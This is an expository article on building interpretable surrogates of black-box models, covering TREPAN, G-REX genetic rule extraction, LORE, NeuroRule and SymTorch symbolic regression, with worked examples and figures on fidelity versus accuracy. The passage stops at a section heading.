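# Approximating black-box models with interpretable surrogates: genetic search, Monte Carlo sampling, transfer and Bayesian networks

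## What a surrogate model is and how it is judged

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. In machine learning the complicated model is usually a neural network or an ensemble, which is a group of models that vote or average their outputs. People call it a black box when they can observe its outputs but its inner workings are hidden or too complex to read. A person can read the surrogate, which may be a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a formula. For example, someone can study the surrogate to learn how the black box treats loan applications.

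Researchers fit a surrogate to the black box's outputs rather than to the true outcomes. A surrogate of a credit model should reject the same applicants as the model, whether or not they would have repaid. The black box is often called the teacher and the surrogate the student, and training the student on the teacher's outputs is called distillation.

### The objective

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the task as a search through a class of readable models for the one with the lowest sum of two terms, a loss for infidelity and a penalty for complexity. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, spell out the loss as an average over a set of inputs. With *f* for the black box and *g* for the surrogate, the two versions combine into

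$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(g(x),f(x))\big]+\lambda R(g)$$

Here *x* is one input, such as an applicant's record, and *P* is the distribution from which the inputs come. The loss ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, ℓ is usually 0 when *g* and *f* agree and 1 when they differ. For a model that outputs a number, it is often the squared difference. 𝔼 is the average over *P*. *R*(*g*) is the size of the surrogate, counted in nodes, rules or terms, and λ is the penalty per unit of size. 𝒢 is the class of models that the builder accepts as readable, such as all decision trees, and "arg min" denotes the member of that class with the lowest total.

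Suppose that a tree with 15 nodes disagrees with the black box on 6% of inputs and a tree with 3 nodes disagrees on 10%. Their totals are 0.06 + 15λ and 0.10 + 3λ, which are equal at λ ≈ 0.0033. Above that value the smaller tree has the lower total, because the builder will give up a third of a percentage point of agreement for each node saved. The mathematics doesn't determine λ, and many builders avoid choosing it by setting a hard limit on size or by keeping the whole Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that can't be made more faithful without becoming more complex.

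The choice of *P* matters as much and gets less attention. The surrogate *g* is global if *P* covers all the inputs that the black box handles, and local if *P* covers only a neighbourhood of one chosen input. A local surrogate is reliable only in that neighbourhood. LIME, a popular method, builds local surrogates by fitting a small linear model around a single prediction. Even a global surrogate depends on *P*. If the black box's training data covered ages 20 to 60 but the builder of the surrogate draws ages evenly from 0 to 100, three fifths of the sample will fall outside the training range. The resulting tree may then largely describe how the black box behaves on people unlike any in its training data.

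### Access to the black box

How freely an analyst can choose *P* depends on their access to the black box. At the lowest level, the analyst has only a table of past inputs and their outputs, and no way to get more. If no record combines a young age with a long criminal history, the analyst has no evidence of how *f* scores such a person. At the second level, the analyst can query *f* freely, so they can make up a record for that person and see the output. The third level adds internal activations, the numbers that a network's intermediate units produce while computing an output.

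Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, sorts older methods in a similar way. "Decompositional" algorithms extract rules from each unit of a network and then combine them, which requires access to the network's internals. "Pedagogical" algorithms treat the network as opaque and look for rules that map inputs directly to outputs.

A surrogate also has more to learn from if it is trained on the black box's probabilities instead of only its yes-or-no answers, because a "yes" may correspond to a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

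A non-gradient method builds *g* without using the gradient of *f*, which measures how much the output of *f* would change for a small change in each input or internal weight. Computing the gradient normally requires access to the weights. For an ensemble of trees, the gradient is useless because the output changes in steps, making the gradient zero almost everywhere. The restriction applies only to *f*, so if *g* is a formula with unknown constants, the builder may fit them by least squares, gradient descent or any other method. Genetic programming, which improves a population of rules or formulas by selection, mutation and recombination, fits the definition. So do drawing random inputs and fitting a Bayesian network (a graph whose edges carry conditional probabilities). A non-gradient method may also read a network's activations, because the network produces them whenever it computes an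 output.

### Trees and rules

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. In a tree for loan applications, the first test might compare income with $30,000. Applicants below that figure get the answer "reject". The others go to a second test, which checks whether they missed a payment in the past year. Those who missed one get "reject", and the rest get "approve". The tests are at the tree's two internal nodes, and the answers are at its three leaves.

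The standard learning algorithms, such as CART and C4.5, build a tree from the top down. At each node they pick the test that best separates the classes among the examples that reach it, and they never revise that choice. Each test divides the examples further, so the lowest tests are based on few of them.

The same tree can be written as one rule: if income is at least $30,000 and there is no missed payment, approve; otherwise reject. Burkart and Huber note that every decision tree can be converted into rules, but the reverse does not hold. In a rule list, the first rule whose condition holds decides the answer, so order matters. A rule set has no order, and an input counts as positive if it satisfies at least one rule.

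### TREPAN, born-again trees and model compression

According to Zhou, rule extraction began at the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant extracted rules from a simple network to explain an expert system's inferences. Many later extractors worked only for particular architectures or training methods. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) removed those restrictions with an algorithm called TREPAN, which uses the network only as an oracle and grows a decision tree from its outputs.

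TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's own output. It then expands the tree one node at a time, always at the node with the highest value of

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node *n* and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 and comes first.

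TREPAN considers at least 1,000 instances when choosing a test at a node. If too few training examples reach the node, it generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path from the root, and the network labels them. This avoids C4.5's problem of having fewer and fewer examples to choose tests from deeper in the tree. The tests may take an "m-of-n" form, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", which combines several ordinary tests in one node. TREPAN makes a node a leaf when it can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. The tree stops growing at 15 internal nodes.

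Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four data sets, using networks with at most one layer of hidden units. They measured accuracy, the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity, the share on which the tree agrees with its network. They reported tree size as the number of internal nodes and as the number of symbols, counting an m-of-n test as *n* symbols.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 size | TREPAN size |
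|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 17.5 | 11.8 / 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 11.2 | 9.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 155.0 | 10.0 / 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 20.1 | 11.2 / 20.8 |

On every data set, the tree built from the network was more accurate than the C4.5 tree built from the raw data, and the difference was statistically significant on all of them except promoters. Craven and Shavlik don't report the total number of queries or the running time, so we don't know how much computation these trees required.

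TREPAN also has a weakness in how it generates inputs. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can produce a patient who is 190 centimetres tall and weighs 40 kilograms. The *P* used for the queries is therefore not quite the same as the *P* used for the fidelity column, which comes from real test cases. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) extended the method beyond single classifiers to ensembles of networks, a network for exchange rates and a network that controlled elevators.

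Leo Breiman and Nong Shang arrived at a similar procedure for ensembles of trees in the same year. They generated inputs, labelled them with the ensemble's output and grew a single "born-again tree" on the result. Like TREPAN's trees, it only approximates the original model. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) applies the name to the stricter problem of constructing the smallest single tree that reproduces the ensemble's behaviour exactly. Its algorithm works through the regions into which the ensemble divides the input space, so it needs the trees themselves and cannot run on queries alone. Vidal and Ferry explain that even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

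Cristian Bucilua, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression in 2006 to reduce the memory and computing time that large, accurate ensembles needed. They trained a single neural network of modest size, the student, to mimic an ensemble. The student was small and fast but not interpretable. For model compression, *R*(*g*) in the objective above would stand for memory or computing time. Distillation into interpretable students uses the same procedure, but *R*(*g*) penalizes models that are hard to interpret.

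Most surrogates are still approximate. Vidal and Ferry note that the solvers which now find provably optimal trees and rule lists for a data set could also build surrogates, with no change except replacing the true labels with the teacher's outputs. They also cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 warning that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. Rudin prefers that people use a readable model from the start. That is good advice for whoever chooses the model, but an outside auditor can't follow it because they don't make that choice.

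### Fidelity against accuracy

Suppose that *f* answers yes or no in ten cases and is right in eight, and that *g* agrees with *f* in nine. The fidelity of *g* is 90%, and its accuracy depends on the case where they disagree. If *f* is right in that case, *g* is wrong and its accuracy is 70%. If *f* is wrong, *g* must be right, because there are only two possible answers, and its accuracy is 90%. With a third possible answer, both could be wrong in that case, and the accuracy of *g* would be 80%. In general, the accuracy of *g* differs from that of *f* by at most one minus the fidelity.

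Accuracy is a much poorer guide to fidelity. If *f* and *g* are each right in eight cases out of ten, they may make the same two mistakes and agree in all ten, or err on different cases and agree in only six.

The promoter data show the effect at a realistic size. The network was right on 90.6% of cases and the tree on 87.6%, but they disagreed on 14.3%, far more than the three-point difference in accuracy. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. Only the network was right on a little under 9% of cases, and only the tree on a little under 6%. A reader who used the tree to explain the network would be misled in both groups.

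Zhou called this conflict the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. Whenever *f* makes a mistake, the builder of *g* must either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou attributes the dilemma to researchers confusing two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is a tool for getting accurate, readable rules, and fidelity to it does not matter. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the rules should explain the network, including its mistakes, so a surrogate that is more accurate than the network is a worse explanation of it.

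An audit belongs to the second kind, so fidelity has to come first. Zhou would drop accuracy from the assessment altogether, which seems too strict, because the accuracy figures were needed to work out how the promoter disagreements divide. Fidelity is also not enough on its own, since *g* can match the outputs of *f* while relying on different features.

### Five criteria and three costs

Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, complained that nearly a decade of active research had made less impact than it should have. They proposed five criteria for judging a method, which Johansson, König and Niklasson set out in *The Truth is in There*. Comprehensibility is the extent to which people can understand the extracted model. Fidelity and accuracy have the meanings given above. Scalability is how the running time and the comprehensibility of the result change as the network, the number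 of features and the training set grow. Generality is the extent to which a method works without special training regimes or restrictions on the architecture. Ideally, the method also works on black boxes that are not neural networks.

Most researchers reported the first three and neglected the other two. Methods that look inside the network have difficulty with scalability. Johansson and colleagues point out that a unit with *n* inputs, each of which can take *k* values, allows up to *kⁿ* combinations. For 20 inputs with three values each, that is about 3.5 billion for one unit. Query-based methods avoid this problem, but they are still subject to Craven and Shavlik's warning that a method has not scaled if it finishes quickly and returns a tree too large to read.

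An older framework that Zhou discusses also includes consistency as a criterion, meaning that rules from different training sessions should classify test examples the same way. Consistency matters a good deal for any method that relies on random inputs.

Comprehensibility is the hardest of the five criteria to measure. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged this in 1996 and counted nodes and symbols as a proxy, and most later work does something similar. Which model looks simpler can depend on what is counted. On the promoter data, TREPAN's trees have fewer nodes than C4.5's (9.2 against 11.2) but more than twice as many symbols. Such counts also don't measure whether the reader knows what the features mean.

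The work of building a surrogate is commonly measured in queries, candidate evaluations and running time. A query gives the black box one input to obtain its output. A candidate evaluation scores one possible surrogate once during the search. Running time is the elapsed time, which depends on the hardware. These measures can differ widely. Suppose a genetic search has 500 rules per generation, runs for 100 generations and scores each rule on the same 1,000 inputs. It evaluates 50,000 candidates and applies rules to inputs 50 million times, but it needs only 1,000 queries because the black box's answers can be stored before the search begins and reused. Those queries may still take more time or money than the rest of the search if the black box is a slow simulator or a service that charges for each call.

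## Evolving rules from a neural network that forecasts advertising effects

Car advertisers want to know how many people will remember their brand. In the data that Johansson and colleagues used, interviewers questioned a group of people every week and recorded two percentages for each make. "Top of mind" is the share who name the make first, and "in mind" is the share who mention it at all. Neural networks had forecast both percentages from advertising budgets clearly better than the linear models common in the trade, but marketing managers could not see the reasons for a forecast. The researchers first tried TREPAN, whose decision trees were more accurate than ordinary ones but still rather complicated. In 2003 they proposed G-REX (Genetic Rule EXtraction), which evolves a short rule to match the network's forecasts. A 2004 study tested it on data for Volvo, Ford, Toyota and Hyundai.

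### Genetic programming step by step

Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and improves it over many generations. In G-REX the programs are rules, which the computer stores as expression trees. One such rule is

`(AND (> TV0 50) (> MP0 20))`

Each operator comes before the things it applies to, so this rule predicts a good week if television spending exceeds 50 and spending on morning papers exceeds 20. AND is the root of the tree, the two comparisons are its branches, and the variables and numbers are its leaves. The digit after a variable is the lag in weeks, so TV0 is television spending in the current week and TV1 is television spending in the week before.

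The user decides what the trees may contain. The terminal set lists what can appear at a leaf, here the input variables and random constants. The function set lists the operators for all other nodes, here comparisons, AND and OR. Mei (2021), in *Towards Better Explainable AI Through Genetic Programming*, gives two conditions for choosing these sets well. Some combination of their elements must be able to solve the problem ("sufficiency"), and every function must accept whatever the others return ("closure"). AND cannot take a number, for instance, so a program that mixes AND with arithmetic needs extra restrictions on where each element may appear.

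The search then runs as follows:

1. Build the first rules by drawing nodes at random from the two sets until every branch ends in a terminal.
2. Score each rule with a fitness function.
3. Select parents, often by tournament: draw a few rules at random and keep the fittest. Weaker rules still have a chance, which preserves variety.
4. Cross two parents by swapping a random branch of one with a random branch of the other.
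5. Mutate a few of the offspring by replacing a random branch with a newly generated one.
6. Return to step 2 with the new generation, and stop after a set number of generations.

In G-REX, fitness is fidelity to the network minus a penalty for length. König, Johansson and Niklasson (2008), in *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*, write out the formula for a version that matches true outcomes. With the network's outputs in their place, it becomes

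$$\text{fitness}(r)=100\cdot\frac{\text{cases where } r \text{ and the network agree}}{\text{all cases}}-p\cdot\text{length}(r)$$

Length counts every function and terminal, so the rule above has length 7. The 2004 paper does not give the size of its penalty, but König and colleagues set *p* to 0.05. At that value, with 100 training weeks, one more week of agreement would add 1 point, enough to offset the penalty for 20 elements.

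### One generation with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The population has two rules:

- A: `(AND (> TV0 50) (> MP0 20))`
- B: `(OR (> TV1 40) (> MP0 35))`

Crossover swaps the second comparison in A with the first in B, which produces two offspring:

- C: `(AND (> TV0 50) (> TV1 40))`
- D: `(OR (> MP0 20) (> MP0 35))`

Mutation then replaces the second comparison in D with a new one:

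- E: `(OR (> MP0 20) (> TV1 65))`

The table compares each rule's answer to "Will this be a good week?" with the network's.

| Week | TV0 | TV1 | MP0 | Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 30 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 40 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 30 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
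| 5 | 90 | 80 | 10 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | 60 | 90 | 30 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | 10 | 60 | 10 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 8 | 70 | 10 | 30 | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 9 | 60 | 70 | 10 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 10 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Agreement | | | | | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Every rule has length 7, so the penalty takes 0.35 points from each. A scores 69.65 and B scores 59.65. Their offspring C scores 89.65 because it combines the useful half of each parent. D is no better than B, and its second comparison has no effect, since any number above 35 is also above 20. Redundant parts like this tend to accumulate over the generations, a problem known as bloat. The penalty counters bloat by favoring shorter rules. The single comparison `(> MP0 20)` gives the same answers as D but scores 59.85 instead of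 59.65. Mutation happened to replace the useless part, and E reaches 79.65. C and E would be the most likely parents of the next generation.

### Results for the four makes

Johansson and colleagues trained their models on 100 weeks of data and tested them on 50. The inputs were weekly advertising spending on television, morning papers, other press, and all other media, such as radio and outdoor advertising.

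The long-term task was to forecast each percentage over about a year. The black box was the average of five small networks, and the measure was R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast. The short-term task was to predict, four weeks ahead, a "good week", in which the percentage would exceed the 66th percentile of the training weeks. The black box for this task was the average of eleven networks, and the models could also use the make's recent scores. The standard trees came from commercial data-mining software. The table gives means over the four makes.

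| Model | Top of mind, R² | In mind, R² | Top of mind, good weeks | In mind, good weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 0.73 | 0.71 | 82% | 84% |
| Standard tree | 0.47 | 0.53 | 62% | 70% |
| Boosted trees (an ensemble) | – | – | 67% | 77% |
| G-REX, from the networks | 0.61 | 0.67 | 85% | 84% |
| G-REX, from the boosted trees | – | – | 68% | 73% |

The evolved rules outperformed the standard trees in every column and matched or beat the networks on good weeks. Johansson later claimed in a doctoral thesis that G-REX rules were significantly more accurate and compact than trees from the standard algorithms.

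The percentages for good weeks should be compared with a baseline. About 66% of the training weeks were not good, so a model that never predicted a good week would have been right for about 66% of those weeks. The paper doesn't give the share of good weeks in the test period, so we can't calculate the same baseline for the 85% result.

It's also unclear why the evolved rules did better than the standard trees. In the long-term task, both methods could build exactly the same expressions, but G-REX searched more widely and learned from the network's outputs instead of the raw data. Learning from the network probably mattered more. Rules from the boosted trees were about as mediocre as the boosted trees themselves. And when König and colleagues ran G-REX directly on the true labels of 13 public data sets, its accuracy averaged 81.1%, against 80.2% for a standard tree, a difference that was not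 statistically significant.

For Toyota's "in mind" score, G-REX produced this rule for a good week:

`(AND (OR (> Prev0 10558) (> TV0 10596)) (AND (> TV1 9320) (> TV0 933)))`

Prev0 is the make's latest known score. The rule requires television spending above 9,320 in the previous week and above 933 in the current one. It also requires either a latest score above 10,558 or television spending above 10,596 in the current week. The paper gives no units for these constants. The rule has 15 elements and does not use newspaper, radio or outdoor advertising. On this task, G-REX was right in 80% of the test weeks and the networks in 84%.

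### Fidelity for Hyundai

Johansson and colleagues report no fidelity figures. They presume that G-REX finds the network's general relationship between input and output because the rules and the networks perform very similarly. The Hyundai results for "top of mind" contradict this, since the networks were right in 74% of the 50 test weeks and the extracted rule in 94%.

Because there are only two possible answers, the rule and the networks agreed whenever both were wrong. They therefore disagreed in 10 weeks if the networks also erred in all three weeks that the rule got wrong, and in 16 if their errors never coincided, so fidelity was between 68% and 80%. Even for Volvo, where both were 92% accurate, fidelity could have been anywhere from 84% to 100%.

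The Hyundai rule is excellent at forecasting, but it fails to explain the networks' predictions in at least a fifth of the test weeks. The authors say they gave fidelity no priority in this study. However, the fitness function rewarded fidelity during training, and reporting it for the test weeks would have required only one more column.

### Other representations and the cost of the search

Changing G-REX's function and terminal sets changes the kind of model it produces. For the long-term forecasts, an if-statement and comparisons gave regression trees. The printed tree for Ford's "in mind" score has seven tests and eight leaves. On that task, G-REX reached an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.62 for the networks.

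Another choice gave fuzzy rules, in which spending can be "high" to a degree between 0 and 1. AND takes the smaller of two degrees, and OR takes the larger. The word "very" squares a degree, so 0.8 becomes 0.64, and "rather" increases it. The Ford rule for a good week is then almost plain English: television spending is rather high and the previous effect is very high. The fuzzy rules were right in 85% of test weeks for "top of mind" and 84% for "in mind", about as often as the ordinary rules were.

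Johansson and colleagues say that genetic programming takes a lot of computation and that they had not tried G-REX on a really large data set, but they report no running times. For a sense of scale, König and colleagues evolved 1,000 rules for 100 generations, or about 100,000 candidate evaluations per run, and made ten runs for each training set. However, G-REX needs only 100 queries to the network for each make and task, one per training week. It can also stop at any time and return the best rule so far.

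### Brevity

The length penalty treats all parts of a tree alike, although a reader may seldom need the deeper ones. König and colleagues therefore proposed "brevity", the average number of tests needed to classify a case:

$$\text{brevity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\text{number of tests applied to case }k)$$

In the paper's example, 59 cases need one test and the other 18 need two, so the brevity is (59 + 36)/77 ≈ 1.23. (The paper prints 1.1234, apparently by mistake.) Lower scores are better, and a tree with a complicated branch for unusual cases can still score well if typical cases need few tests.

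Replacing length with brevity in the fitness function reduced the average number of tests over the 13 data sets from 5.02 to 1.86. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.1%, which was not significant. However, some of this reduction came from rules that barely distinguished between cases. On one set of credit data, the rules used 1.06 tests per applicant and were 70.7% accurate, but their AUC was 0.534. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

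### Two objectives instead of a penalty

In 2019, Benjamin Evans, Bing Xue and Mengjie Zhang evolved decision trees using two separate objectives instead of a length penalty. Mei describes the objectives as agreement with the black box and the number of split points in the tree. Agreement is an F1 score, which combines the fraction of the tree's positive predictions that the black box also makes and the fraction of the black box's positive predictions that the tree also makes.

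The selection procedure resembles NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for optimizing several objectives at once. One tree dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The algorithm ranks trees by dominance, so a small tree with moderate agreement can survive beside a larger, more faithful one. The result is a Pareto front. joaovictortinoco explains in *XAI*, a copy of the code with its documentation, that the method then takes the tree with the highest F1 from that front. This loses much of the benefit of a front, since a user might prefer a slightly less faithful tree half the size.

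According to the abstract in SIGEVO's *TOC GECCO 2019 GP* (2019), a single tree could approximate networks with 200 layers and ensembles of 500 trees. The abstract also reports that the trees were far simpler than those of existing methods, with comparable fidelity, but gives no figures.

Verma and Gupta (2021) measure fidelity directly in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*. Their method, MAGIX, collects conditions from many LIME explanations and uses a genetic algorithm to combine them into rules. Fitness is mutual information, which measures how much a rule reveals about the black box's answer. Suppose a model puts 1,600 of 2,000 inputs in class 0. A rule that predicts class 0 for 1,000 inputs and matches the model on 800 of them is no better than a random choice of inputs, yet its F1 is 0.615. A rule that covers 600 inputs and matches the model on all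 of them has a lower F1, 0.545. Mutual information correctly ranks the second rule higher, at 0.118 compared with 0 for the first.

With 20 rules, MAGIX matched the black box on 42% to 99.7% of test inputs across ten data sets. This fidelity also depended heavily on how the inputs were chosen. On Statlog, a data set with seven classes, it was 99.6% on real inputs, 82% when Verma and Gupta drew each feature separately from its observed frequencies, and 33% when they drew each one uniformly from its range. The search also took a lot of computation, evolving 600 to 1,500 rules over 1,000 to 2,500 generations for every class. MAGIX nevertheless went into daily use in a digital marketing platform, where its rules show marketers which groups of users receive which offers.

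### Evolving the inputs instead of the rules

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which instead uses evolution to explain a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan. LORE evolves a set of similar applicants and fits a decision tree to the black box's decisions about them.

The population begins as copies of the applicant *x*. Crossover swaps feature values between two applicants, and mutation draws new values from the distribution of each feature. With *b* for the black box and *d* for a distance between 0 and 1, the fitness of a made-up applicant *z* is

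$$I[b(z)=b(x)]+(1-d(x,z))-I[z=x]$$

where *I* is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An applicant at distance 0.1 with the same decision scores 1.9, and an exact copy of *x* scores only 1. A second run rewards the opposite decision, so the final set has examples from both sides of the boundary. Guidotti and colleagues used 1,000 applicants in total and ten generations, which implies roughly 10,000 queries to explain a single decision.

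In one of their examples, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is rejected. The tree's path gives the reason: age at most 25, job as a clerk, and income at most 900. LORE then looks for the paths that end in approval and require the fewest changes. Two paths require only one change each, either an income above 900 or a different job.

Across three data sets and several kinds of black box, LORE's trees had an average fidelity (F1 score) of 0.993, but this is an overestimate because it was measured on the same inputs that trained the trees. On the case being explained, tree and black box agreed 96.2% of the time. LORE's advice on how to change a decision, such as a rejected application, was much less reliable. When the researchers made the suggested changes, the black box gave the decision the tree predicted only 58.8% of the time. With the other ways of generating inputs that they tried,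 the figure was 35% to 50%.

### A successor from 2026

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) return to evolving rules for a whole network in *NeuroRule*. Each candidate is a set of if-then rules. The rules whose conditions hold cast weighted votes for a class, and a default rule sets the class when none applies. Fitness is the share of inputs on which the rule set and the network agree. NSGA-II also minimizes the number of conditions as a separate objective. A run evolves 100 candidates over 200 generations, which takes about 20,000 evaluations. The paper does not report running times.

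Kodavanti and colleagues trained small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients with middling values and kept those with extreme values for a separate test. The second objective made the rule sets much smaller, cutting the average number of conditions from between 39 and 197, depending on the data, to between 1.5 and 13.9. With both objectives, the rule sets evolved from the networks were smaller in only six of nine comparisons than those the same search evolved from the true labels, although Kodavanti and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller.

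Like the 2004 study, the paper reports accuracy on true labels but not fidelity, which has to be inferred. On the breast cancer data, the network was trained on the middle 80% of patients and was right on essentially every ordinary test patient, so the concise rules' accuracy of 94.7% there is essentially their fidelity too. On the extreme patients, the network's accuracy dropped to 75.9% while the rules' was 92.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of cases. The authors take the rules' better accuracy as a sign that they capture general principles. They may be right, but a doctor who read the rules to learn how the network treats unusual patients would not see many of its mistakes.

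They also tested the method without the training data. The program drew random inputs from each feature's range, used the network to label them, and evolved rules solely to agree with those labels. On ordinary heart patients, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. The authors suggest that the rules copied the network's behaviour in regions where it had seen little data and was often wrong. If so, the rules may have become more faithful to the network over the full range of inputs while becoming less accurate on patients, but the paper has no fidelity figures to check this.

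## Evolving equations that stand in for parts of a neural network

The evolved rules described so far imitate whole models and mostly assign inputs to one of a few classes. Each part of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, so an equation suits it better than a rule. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits given inputs and outputs. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that applies this search to single components of a trained network and can then run the network with the equation in the component's place. The search needs the network's activations but not its gradients.

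### From recorded activations to an equation

The procedure has five steps:

1. The user picks a component and runs the network on sample data while the software records the component's inputs and outputs.
2. A search program called PySR looks for equations that reproduce the recorded outputs. If the component has several outputs, each gets its own search.
3. PySR keeps the best equation it has found at each level of complexity, which gives a Pareto front.
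4. The user chooses an equation from the front or lets a scoring formula choose.
5. The software removes the component and inserts the equation. The user can then train the rest of the network further so that it adapts to the change.

Like G-REX, PySR uses genetic programming, but it evolves equations instead of rules. It evolves several populations and occasionally moves equations between them. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes its core as a loop that evolves equations, simplifies them and optimizes their constants. Simplifying turns *x* + *x* + *x* into 3*x*, for example. Optimizing the constants matters because random mutation alone would rarely find a value such as 0.59. *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains PySR's adaptive parsimony, which penalizes equations of sizes that are already common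 in the population so that the search keeps exploring both short and long ones.

Complexity is the number of nodes in the equation's tree, although users can make some operators count for more. By default, SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as three. The score for equation *j* compares it with the next simpler equation on the front:

$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j-\text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

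Suppose the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as complexity rises from 5 to 7. The equation of complexity 7 then scores −ln(0.1)/2, or about 1.15. If the next equation has complexity 10 and a loss of 0.008, it scores ln(1.25)/3, or about 0.07, so the software picks the equation of complexity 7. A high score means that an equation improves sharply on the next simpler one, but its loss may still be too high for the user's purpose.

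### Force laws from graph networks

The method goes back to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to simulated particles that attract or repel each other. The black box was a graph network, which treats particles as nodes and pairs of particles as edges. One component, the edge model, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds the messages that reach each particle, and a second component, the node model, turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. Physicists calculate acceleration in the same way, by finding the force from each neighbour, adding the forces and dividing by the mass.

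This structure makes the search much smaller because the trained network supplies separate inputs and outputs for each component, so each equation can be searched for separately. With *N* candidate equations for the edge model and *N* for the node model, the two searches cover 2*N* candidates, while a search on the raw data has to consider all *N*² combinations. If *N* is a billion, that is two billion candidates instead of a billion billion. Tan and colleagues report that symbolic regression on the raw particle data failed to recover the forces.

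The split helps only if the messages carry the forces in a simple form. In two dimensions a force has two components, and if a message also has only two numbers, it must be a linear mixture of those components (ignoring mass). This is because the node model must turn one message into one force when a particle has one neighbour, and the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces when it has several. Only a linear function can do both, and a linear function that produces every possible force from two numbers can be reversed to recover the message from the force. A message of 100 numbers can hold the same information in many complicated forms.

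Tan and colleagues tested four force laws, each with two message components to explain, for a total of eight cases. Networks with 100-number messages yielded the right form of equation in four cases. Networks with two-number messages yielded it in all eight, as did networks that started with 100 numbers and had the least variable ones pruned during training. (These counts include equations with small flaws, such as a missing coordinate.) Yet the networks predicted about equally well; for charged particles, the average error was 18.2 with the long messages and 19.4 with the pruned ones. A network can therefore be accurate even if no short equation describes any of its components.

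The table shows the end of one Pareto front, for a pruned network trained on an inverse-square force. It leaves out scale factors and added constants. The scores are calculated from the losses.

| Complexity | Form of the equation | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
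| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Here Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis, *r* is the total distance, and m₂ is the neighbour's mass. An inverse-square force has the components Δx/r³ and Δy/r³, so the equation of complexity 18 is the correct law measured along a slanted axis. It only narrowly beats the equation of complexity 16, although its loss is half as large. The particle's own mass is missing because the edge model learned the acceleration the neighbour causes, from which that mass cancels out. The search used 5,000 recorded examples and took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip.

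Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. They trained a graph network on a simulation of 215,854 clumps of dark matter to predict the excess of matter at each clump. The formula they extracted from the network had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. When they left the densest fifth of the clumps out of training, the network's error on those clumps was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089.

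The formula must differ considerably from the network on the dense clumps, but the researchers wanted to understand dark matter, not reproduce the network. After extracting the formula, they refitted its constants to the simulation data. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction *using* a network rather than *for* one.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

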